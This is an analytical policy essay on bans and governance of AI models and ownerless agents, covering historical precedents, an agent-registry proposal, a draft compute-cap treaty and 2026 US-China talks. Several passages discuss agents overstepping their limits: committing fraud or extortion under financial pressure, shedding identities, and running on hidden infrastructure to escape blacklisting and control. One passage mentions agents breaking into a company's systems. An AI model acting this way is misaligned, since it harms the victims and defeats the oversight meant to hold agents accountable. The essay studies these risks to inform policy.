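A startup that lost access to a Chinese model would usually have a safe substitute, such as an American model. Someone who wanted help with hacking would probably look for a model modified to remove its refusals. A ban on models would therefore tend to move lawful users to lawful suppliers and leave the black market to people who already wanted to do harm.

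### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's privacy regulator made ChatGPT unavailable in the country from 31 March to 28 April 2023, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). Economists used the ban to study what happens when people suddenly lose an AI tool.

An early result that people still cite has not held up. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italians became about 50% less likely to release software in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and it then disappeared.

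Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which studied over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on either side of the ban. Overall output did not fall. Less experienced Italian users became about 10% more likely to be active on the site, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

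Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months. They found that coding activity fell by 6.4% among Italians during the ban, and by about 15% among newcomers. Their study is the better guide to a lasting ban because it covers a longer period, but the two studies differ even on whether beginners gained or lost.

Both teams looked for signs of evasion. Kreitmeir and Raschky used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. Google searches about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day after the ban and faded over the next three. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9% over the week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. The searches show interest in getting round the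 ban but don't measure how many people did so.

Bonabi and colleagues checked whether programmers had moved to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that remained available. If they had, activity should have fallen less in the programming languages Copilot fully supported. It fell by about 5% in those languages and 8.5% in the others, but the difference is small enough to be chance, so the team found no evidence of a large switch. Copilot also cost money, while ChatGPT had been free.

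The ban had costs for lawful businesses. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) reports research by Jeremy Bertomeu and others, which found that shares of Italian companies in industries quick to adopt such tools returned 8.7% less during the ban than those of similar European companies.

These studies contain no evidence that anyone turned to crime. The order was aimed at OpenAI, and Italians who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT were generally doing the same work as before. The order would have been easier to evade with an open-weight model.

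### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is a closer parallel to a ban on agents. Bitcoin miners earn coins by running computers that compete to add transactions to the currency's shared record. Like self-sovereign agents, they have to earn more than they spend on running their machines.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had 46% of the world's Bitcoin mining power in April 2021. Its estimate fell to zero in July and August, then rose to about 22% in September. Miners probably hid their location in those two months, so the true share may never have reached zero. The American share rose from 17% in April to 35% in August. Worldwide mining power fell by about half in early summer and recovered by the end of the year.

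The ban roughly halved China's share of Bitcoin mining but reduced mining worldwide for only a few months. It also made mining dirtier. Alex de Vries and colleagues (2022) estimated that the share of Bitcoin's electricity from renewable sources fell from about 42% in 2020 to 25% in August 2021, because miners had lost access to Chinese hydropower.

Many of the miners moved to countries where their business was legal, and others carried on in secret. There is no sign that many turned to fraud, but their machines could do little besides mining, whereas an AI agent can do many kinds of work, including crime. Still, an agent that lost its lawful income in one country could look for lawful work in another, as many miners did. The pressure toward crime would be greatest if every country banned such agents, because no lawful market would be left.

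### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Some people used it for privacy, and others used it to launder stolen money. By the time the US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, the service had handled more than $7 billion, of which the analytics firm Elliptic traced at least $1.5 billion to crime.

Chainalysis, another analytics firm, found that the money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68% in the month after the sanctions. North Korean hackers moved much of their laundering to a rival called Sinbad. American and European authorities seized Sinbad's website in November 2023, and within months the hackers were using Tornado Cash again. It was still under sanctions, but nobody could seize its unchangeable contracts in the same way.

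The sanctions greatly reduced total use for a time, but determined criminals could still use the service. Lawful users had more reason to leave because they had more to lose from breaking sanctions. There is no evidence that the people who left became launderers.

In most of these cases total activity fell, at least for a while, and some of the remaining activity moved elsewhere. None of the studies measured the share of formerly lawful participants who went on to commit other crimes, and Ball's argument depends on that share.

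### Would agents behave like people?

Unlike a bootlegger, who needs money to live, an agent can stop operating. Qu and colleagues consider agents that pursue goals their developers set and don't rewrite those goals. If the developer told such an agent to earn money lawfully, it might shut down when lawful work ran out. Qu and colleagues expect good alignment to make agents less likely to turn to crime, but they don't think it can rule crime out over a long period of financial pressure.

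An agent can need money without having human desires. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson imagines an agent whose only goal is to read Proust. It must still pay for computing to read, so losing money would leave it worse off. It therefore has a reason to earn money, but whether it would steal depends on its training and instructions. Someone who deliberately releases an agent can choose a model whose refusals have been removed.

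Another objection is that crime may pay better even when lawful work is available. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise its revenue may discover this for itself, however harmless its original purpose. Take the agent with a computing bill of about $227 a week for GLM-5.2, and suppose it could earn $300 a week lawfully and always chose whatever paid best:

| What crime would bring in | Without a ban | With a ban |
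|---|---|---|
| $200 a week | Works lawfully | Can't pay its bill and stops |
| $260 a week | Works lawfully | Turns to crime |
| $400 a week | Commits crime | Commits crime |

Only the agent that could make $260 from crime turns criminal because of the ban. If the government also pressured hosts and raised the agent's computing bill to $280, this agent would stop too. A ban that made computing more expensive for ownerless agents would therefore push fewer of them into crime than one that only closed lawful jobs.

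Lawful income can also pay for crime. An agent that earns $300 a week from honest programming could spend its surplus on an extortion scheme, and its clients might give it passwords that it could steal. Qu and colleagues point to RentAHuman, a website where agents can already hire people for physical tasks, and imagine an agent that hires couriers to distribute drugs. A ban on lawful work would take away some of the money for such schemes, a benefit that Ball's argument leaves out.

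### Ball's alternative

Ball would let ownerless agents work as long as they obey the law. His system has four main parts:

- Every agent would have a unique identifier that it kept for life, much as Americans keep a Social Security number.
- If an agent worked for someone, everyone it dealt with could see that it belonged to a responsible person.
- An ownerless agent would have its own identifier. If it committed a crime, companies would refuse its business and the authorities would freeze its assets.
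- Ownerless agents would face extra restrictions in the physical world, where some equipment might be open only to agents with a responsible human behind them.

The identifier could belong to a single running agent or to the model behind it. Ball considers a form of collective punishment in which, if some agents committed crimes, companies would blacklist every ownerless agent that used the same model. He thinks this would give the AI systems that develop new models a reason to align them well. Blacklisting would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong, and it would be hard to apply to open-weight models because an agent could run a modified copy under another name.

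Blacklisting works by giving lawful agents something to lose. Let *G* be what an agent would gain from a fraud, *q* the chance that someone catches it, *A* the assets the authorities could seize and *F* the future lawful profit it would give up. If the agent keeps the proceeds even when caught, the fraud pays when

*G* > *q* × (*A* + *F*)

Suppose the agent has $1,000 that the authorities could seize and a 50% chance of being caught. Its lawful surplus of $73 a week comes to about $3,800 over a year, so a fraud has to bring in more than about $2,400 to be worth the risk of losing both. Under a total ban, the agent has no lawful profit to lose, and any fraud that brings in more than $500 is worthwhile. This supports Ball's view that a ban would remove a reason to behave well.

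But Ball also expects competition to push agents' earnings down to subsistence. If the surplus fell to $5 a week, a year's lawful profit would be $260, and any fraud worth more than $630 would be profitable. Blacklisting would then deter little more than the ban did, unless the agent valued survival for its own sake or had a lot of money that the authorities could reach.

### Why a criminal agent would register

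A criminal agent has no obvious reason to register. Pearson concedes that registration would mostly cover agents that were already fairly law-abiding. The system has to work by making it harder for unregistered agents to operate.

Computing is the natural place to start, because every agent needs it. Hosts could demand a valid identifier before running anything. The law could also make anyone who traded with an unregistered agent liable for the harm it did. Pearson cites Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, who compares such agents to ships that belong to no country, which lose protections that other ships have under maritime law. Companies could presume that an unregistered agent is unlawful and refuse to serve it.

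An agent could still run on private hardware, use a host that ignored the rules or steal another agent's credentials. It could also pay a person to open accounts in their own name. Qu and colleagues note that some services already accept cryptocurrency for model use and cloud computing, so the agent might not need a bank.

A registered agent could try to escape its record by discarding the identity attached to its past crimes while keeping its money and abilities. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this identity shedding and proposes identifiers that an agent can't sell or transfer. These would stop a blacklisted agent from buying a clean record, but they wouldn't necessarily stop it from copying its memory to a new machine and applying for a new identifier.

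This is hard to prevent because an agent has no fixed boundary. As Pearson describes it, an agent is a short program that repeatedly calls a model, and its owner can replace the program, model or memory. The authorities might punish an identifier that is no longer attached to whatever made the decision.

A deposit would make a new identity expensive. If every agent had to put up $10,000 to register, it would lose that sum each time it abandoned an identity with a bad record. Pearson sees two difficulties. An ownerless agent would have to earn or borrow the deposit before it could work lawfully, so it might start out in the unregistered economy. Too high a deposit would also drive agents away from the system, much as a ban would.

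Freezing assets is easiest when a bank or another company holds them. If an agent runs on the sealed infrastructure Hu and Rong describe, no court order could move its bitcoin, though governments could still make the bitcoin hard to spend.

### Who would run it, and the cost to privacy

Ball thinks the system would probably fail if the US government led it, because he considers the government incompetent and Americans distrust federal identification schemes. He expects federal and state governments to partner with a company or nonprofit that may not exist yet. He says nobody is close to building the system.

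Whoever ran the registry would have great power over agents and their users. A mistaken entry on the blacklist could shut down an honest business within minutes, so appeals would have to be quick. Chaffer and colleagues propose decentralised tribunals that could settle disputes at machine speed. Countries would also have to recognise one another's identifiers. Otherwise, an agent might register wherever the checks were weakest, as shipowners do when they register in countries with lax rules.

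People would need identifiers too, since the system has to connect an agent to its owner. Ball wants to protect anonymous speech, and suggests that social-media users could prove they were human without revealing their names. But he would not let people use large amounts of cloud computing or order synthetic DNA anonymously.

Even with those protections, a registry could reveal a great deal, because an agent's identifier could link everything it does for a person, such as booking medical appointments, contacting a lawyer and buying books. South Korea's identity checks are a warning. From 2007 the country required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular sites run by one company. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement the following year.

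A ban on ownerless agents would have much of the same drawback. Cloud companies would still have to check every customer's identity, because they can't refuse ownerless agents without knowing which customers have a human behind them.

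## Whether countries could ban together, and what earlier bans achieved

Many objections to bans assume that one country acts alone while companies elsewhere carry on. Supporters of a ban can accept these objections and still argue that the countries able to build the capability should ban it together. Few countries would have to join, since only the United States and China had developers near the frontier in 2026. They could enforce the ban through chips and data centres, which are much easier to find than model files.

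*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such an agreement. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, published a far more detailed one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to lead an agreement that eventually covers every country.

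The treaty is meant to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. It wasn't designed to stop hacking tools or self-sovereign agents, but its limits are low enough to stop anyone from training a new frontier model by today's methods.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

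| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs permission and monitoring, and may use only approved techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times as much computing as the upper limit allows, and training GPT-5 about 66 times as much. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They limit computing instead, and set the limit low to leave a margin for error.

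For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, would then have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

Enforcing the limits requires knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility and list it in a register. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips and keep running existing models under supervision. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. This is feasible because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and another, ASML, makes all the machines that print their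 finest features.

Secret clusters are the main difficulty. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the upper limit, and discuss how easily governments could find them:

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Chance of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably good |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Poor |
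| 16 | 2 years | Poor |

A country could therefore break the limit in less than two weeks with a cluster that its rivals might never find. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is far from superintelligence, so one such run would not be a disaster. A serious attempt at superintelligence would need many more chips or a long series of runs, and more people would know about it. This is partly why the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

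### Inspections and penalties

The United States and China would form the treaty's Executive Council, which other powers could join later. Any country could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule is stronger: an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it.

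The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country check compliance itself, using satellites, spies and the data that inspectors collect. If one country vetoed an inspection, the other would at least know that the vetoing country had something to explain.

Each country would punish its own researchers and companies for violations. The draft doesn't specify penalties, except that they should match the offence and deter others. A government that broke the rules could face closer monitoring, the loss of its chips or economic sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb an offending country's hardware, whether or not that country had signed. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

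The power to attack is the least credible part of the treaty. The United States might bomb a data centre in a small country, but it would hesitate to bomb one in China, which has nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist, but they think it would emerge if leaders came to see superintelligence as a threat to their own survival.

### Models that are already public

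Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using already published weights. The limit of 10²³ operations on further training would only keep people from greatly improving those models.

It would not keep them from removing the safeguards. The House committees put the cost of doing this to a recent Zhipu model at about $4,400. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, that money buys

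(4,400 / 2) × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8 × 10²¹ operations

This is less than a tenth of the limit on further training, and low enough that nobody would have to report it.

Running a self-sovereign agent would also remain possible. None of the draft's fifteen articles forbids agents without owners, or the publication of weights as such. The rule on clusters would affect some large models because it also counts memory, with a limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3 needs about 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed, so an agent's host would have to run it in a declared facility. GLM-5.2 needs about 380 gigabytes and could run on five H100s without inspection.

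The treaty would mainly affect future models. If it had taken effect in early 2026, nobody could lawfully have trained anything like GLM-5.3, and criminals would have had only older models to use. This is why Scher and colleagues want to stop before dangerous systems exist. Once a model can do serious damage just by running, inspectors have to check what people use it for, which is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

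### Falling costs and the ban on research

Any fixed limit on computing weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If this continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations when the treaty begins would eventually take only 10²², and anyone could train it without asking. With an *r*-fold fall each year, the time until then is

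*t* = ln(10²⁴ / 10²²) / ln(*r*) = ln(100) / ln(*r*) years

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years until nobody needs permission |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 7.5-fold | 2.3 |

The middle row uses the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. The last row uses the faster rate implied by comparing GPT-4 with Mistral's 2024 model. Inspectors could lower the limits to keep up, but they would then have to watch ever smaller clusters. They might end up inspecting home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally wrong even if it worked.

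The proposed treaty aims to slow improvements in AI by restricting research on more efficient training, training across scattered machines, and better AI chips. A technical body would decide which research to prohibit and which only to monitor. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Developers in the middle band could use only approved techniques, so a secret discovery would be of little use in a lawful training run. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

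If these rules slowed the yearly fall from threefold to 1.5-fold, the limits would last about 11 years instead of four. But ideas are harder to police than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. They suggest interviewing researchers and tracking where they work, but admit that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop an alternative approach unnoticed. They also assume that AI systems can't yet do much of this research, which is a less safe assumption in late 2026 than it was in August 2025.

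The research ban would face a legal fight in the United States too. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule was constitutional. Machine learning has far more researchers than bomb design, and most are used to publishing their work.

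### Deterrence instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a moratorium to fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They write that a treaty without verification would be "toothless".

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that fear of sabotage can deter a country from building a superintelligence to dominate its rivals. If it tried, they could steal its plans, corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

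The two plans overlap. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty but keep sabotage and force as a fallback, while Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence but also want countries to explain in advance what would provoke an attack and to open data centres to inspection. The treaty adds agreed limits, so a government knows which training runs its rivals will tolerate. Under deterrence alone, it would have to guess, and a wrong guess could start a war.

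Deterrence also works badly against the models that worry governments most today. A company that trains a model for hacking isn't making a bid for world domination, and the training run may be too small to attract attention. Once the company has published the weights, bombing its data centre won't remove the copies that others have downloaded.

Hendrycks and colleagues want a separate policy for terrorists and small hostile states because they may not respond to threats. Governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, licensing each sale and tracking where the chips go. A chip could check its location and switch itself off if someone smuggled it into an unauthorized country. Companies would protect their model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees from stealing them, though probably not the best foreign spies.

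Another proposal is an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. This would still allow most open-weight models. It would not need every country's cooperation at first, because few can train such a model. It also fits Amodei's view that the United States and China might cooperate against biological weapons made with AI. But the countries would have to agree on a test of this capability, and existing biology tests mostly measure what a model is willing to say.

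### Nuclear and biological weapons

Both plans draw heavily on nuclear arms control. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated in 2004 that about 40 could build them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let five countries keep their weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any. IAEA inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left before testing a bomb in 2006.

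The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Many countries felt safe under American or Soviet protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Kennedy's figure was also a warning rather than a careful forecast. Still, the bomb's history is good evidence that many countries can choose not to build a weapon they are able to build, at least when the essential materials are hard to make and rivals are watching.

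Biological weapons are a much less encouraging case. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned developing and stockpiling them but included no routine inspections. Dozens of countries could probably have made such weapons, because the equipment resembles what vaccine factories and breweries use.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

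The ban may still have discouraged other countries. Biological weapons are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own people, so many governments had little reason to want them. But the Soviet case shows that a promise without inspections can fail badly when a powerful state wants to cheat. It supports the MIRI researchers' insistence on inspections and the warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* about treaties without them.

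### Encryption

Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Until 1996 the United States regulated exports of strong encryption as weapons exports, and companies could generally sell only weakened versions with 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find one such key in three and a half hours by trying possible values until one worked.

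Strong encryption spread despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Supporters later printed the source code of a newer version as books, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages back into computers. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

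The controls delayed the use of strong encryption in ordinary products, because American companies often sold foreigners a weaker web browser. They also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weak keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

This was mostly an American policy, so it doesn't prove a worldwide ban would have failed. But a worldwide ban would have had to stop programmers in dozens of countries from using mathematics they already understood on computers they already owned.

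### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The most successful of these bans was on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Many industrial countries could make CFCs, but a few companies made most of them, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut production and later to end it. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the use of ozone-depleting chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

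Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the agreement, which gave those countries a reason to join. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. Chemical companies could also sell replacements, so countries could ban the chemicals and still have refrigerators.

From about 2012, emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, rose when they should have been falling. Scientists measured the gas in the air and traced a large share of the increase to eastern China, where manufacturers were illegally using it to make insulating foam. China acted against the manufacturers, and emissions had dropped sharply by 2019. Governments could respond because anyone with the right instruments can detect the gas from far away.

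The draft AI treaty copies the trade rule by barring members from selling AI chips to countries that stay out. But it offers no equally good substitute for frontier models. People could keep their existing models and develop specialised ones, but companies and armies would have to do without the next general model.

### Human germline editing

Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in ways that the resulting person can pass on to their children. The tools are cheap, and many fertility clinics could probably learn to use them. No worldwide treaty forbids germline editing. Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 countries prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, a few with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it.

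In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A third child with edited genes was born later. Other scientists condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

As far as is known, nobody repeated the experiment for years afterwards. The incentive was weak because parents can usually avoid passing on a serious genetic disease by screening embryos instead, and a scientist who edited an embryo would risk their career. That restraint may not last, as American start-ups announced plans in 2025 to research embryo editing.

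Breaking a ban once could have wider effects with AI models than with gene editing. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment broke the rules and produced three children, whereas a dangerous model published once could be copied thousands of times by the end of the day.

### Where AI fits

These cases suggest that a ban is easier to enforce when the activity needs something scarce and is visible to others, when a good substitute exists, and when few people gain much by cheating.

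| Activity | Scarce inputs | Visible activity | Substitutes | Incentive to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Tests, and often factories | Protection by an ally | High for threatened states |
| Biological weapons | Few | Rarely | Other weapons | High for some states |
| Strong encryption | None | Rarely | None | High for businesses and private users |
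| CFCs | Chemical plants, with few large producers | Emissions show up in the air | Good replacements | Modest savings |
| Germline editing | A fertility clinic and skilled staff | Only if someone reveals it | Embryo screening | Low for most scientists |
| Training a frontier model | Thousands of advanced chips | Large data centres, but not small ones | Older or specialised models | Very high |
| Publishing weights | A capable model | Always, if the release is public | Paid access to a closed model | Moderate for developers |
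| Copying published weights | None | Rarely | Lawful models | High for people who want no safeguards |
| Running an ownerless agent | Servers, for the largest models | Hard to tell from other agents | Agents with owners | High for criminals, low for most others |

Training a frontier model is more like building a nuclear weapon than making CFCs. The chips are scarce and the largest data centres are easy to see, but a government that cheats could gain a huge military advantage. Monitoring is also harder than with nuclear material. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb, and that amount stays fixed, while the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. Inspectors also can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is being used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. The draft treaty deals with this through cameras, power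 measurements and limits on how fast chips can exchange data, since training needs much faster connections than running a model.

Copying a model is even harder to stop than the spread of encryption was. Foreign programmers had to write much of their own encryption software, whereas someone who downloads a model gets the developer's entire work at once. A worldwide agreement would help limit hosting, because a host that left one member country could not set up in another, but it could not stop people from keeping private copies.

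Publication is easier to control than copying. Only a few companies can release a frontier model, and they do it openly, so two governments could stop most releases by ordering perhaps a dozen developers not to publish. The large CFC producers were in a similar position in 1987. But the agreement would have to hold every time, because a single leak of weights can supply everyone, whereas a leak of CFCs does damage in proportion to its size.

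None of the precedents fits ownerless agents exactly. Almost everyone who wants an agent to do useful work could use one with an owner, so they would lose little from a ban. Germline editing is in a similar position, and a shared rule might discourage respectable companies for years. It would do less to stop the people who told Ball they intend to release such agents. A worldwide ban would also increase the pressure toward crime that worries Ball.

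Agreements to restrict the largest training runs and the publication of a few clearly dangerous models have the best chance of success. Even these would require two governments that trust each other very little to accept inspections as good as nuclear inspections.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. One of the eight results listed in People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) concerns AI. The two countries agreed to hold an AI Dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

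Both governments confirmed the channel, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. As of 17 November, public statements had not explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such a channel could help prevent a misunderstanding, as it might have in July if OpenAI's agents had broken into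 a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face. But it doesn't limit what either country may train or publish.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a more specific understanding, that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two countries had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the new understanding would extend that principle to other major military operations.

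Bessent described the new understanding in a television interview, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Nobody has said what counts as a major military action, or how one country could check that a human in the other had made the decision. The two governments also haven't announced limits on training runs, rules for publishing weights or a policy on agents without owners.

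These talks match a few of the early steps that the MIRI researchers recommend. Under their plan, the two countries start with joint declarations and a hotline, then notify each other before large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. By early December 2026, the countries had agreed to create the hotline but had announced no plan to share information about training runs.

Chip controls could become a serious obstacle to a joint treaty. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A treaty would require the United States to give up that lead, and China to open its data centres to the country that is trying to keep chips out of them. Trump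 and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to deal with import duties and the future of their tariff truce.
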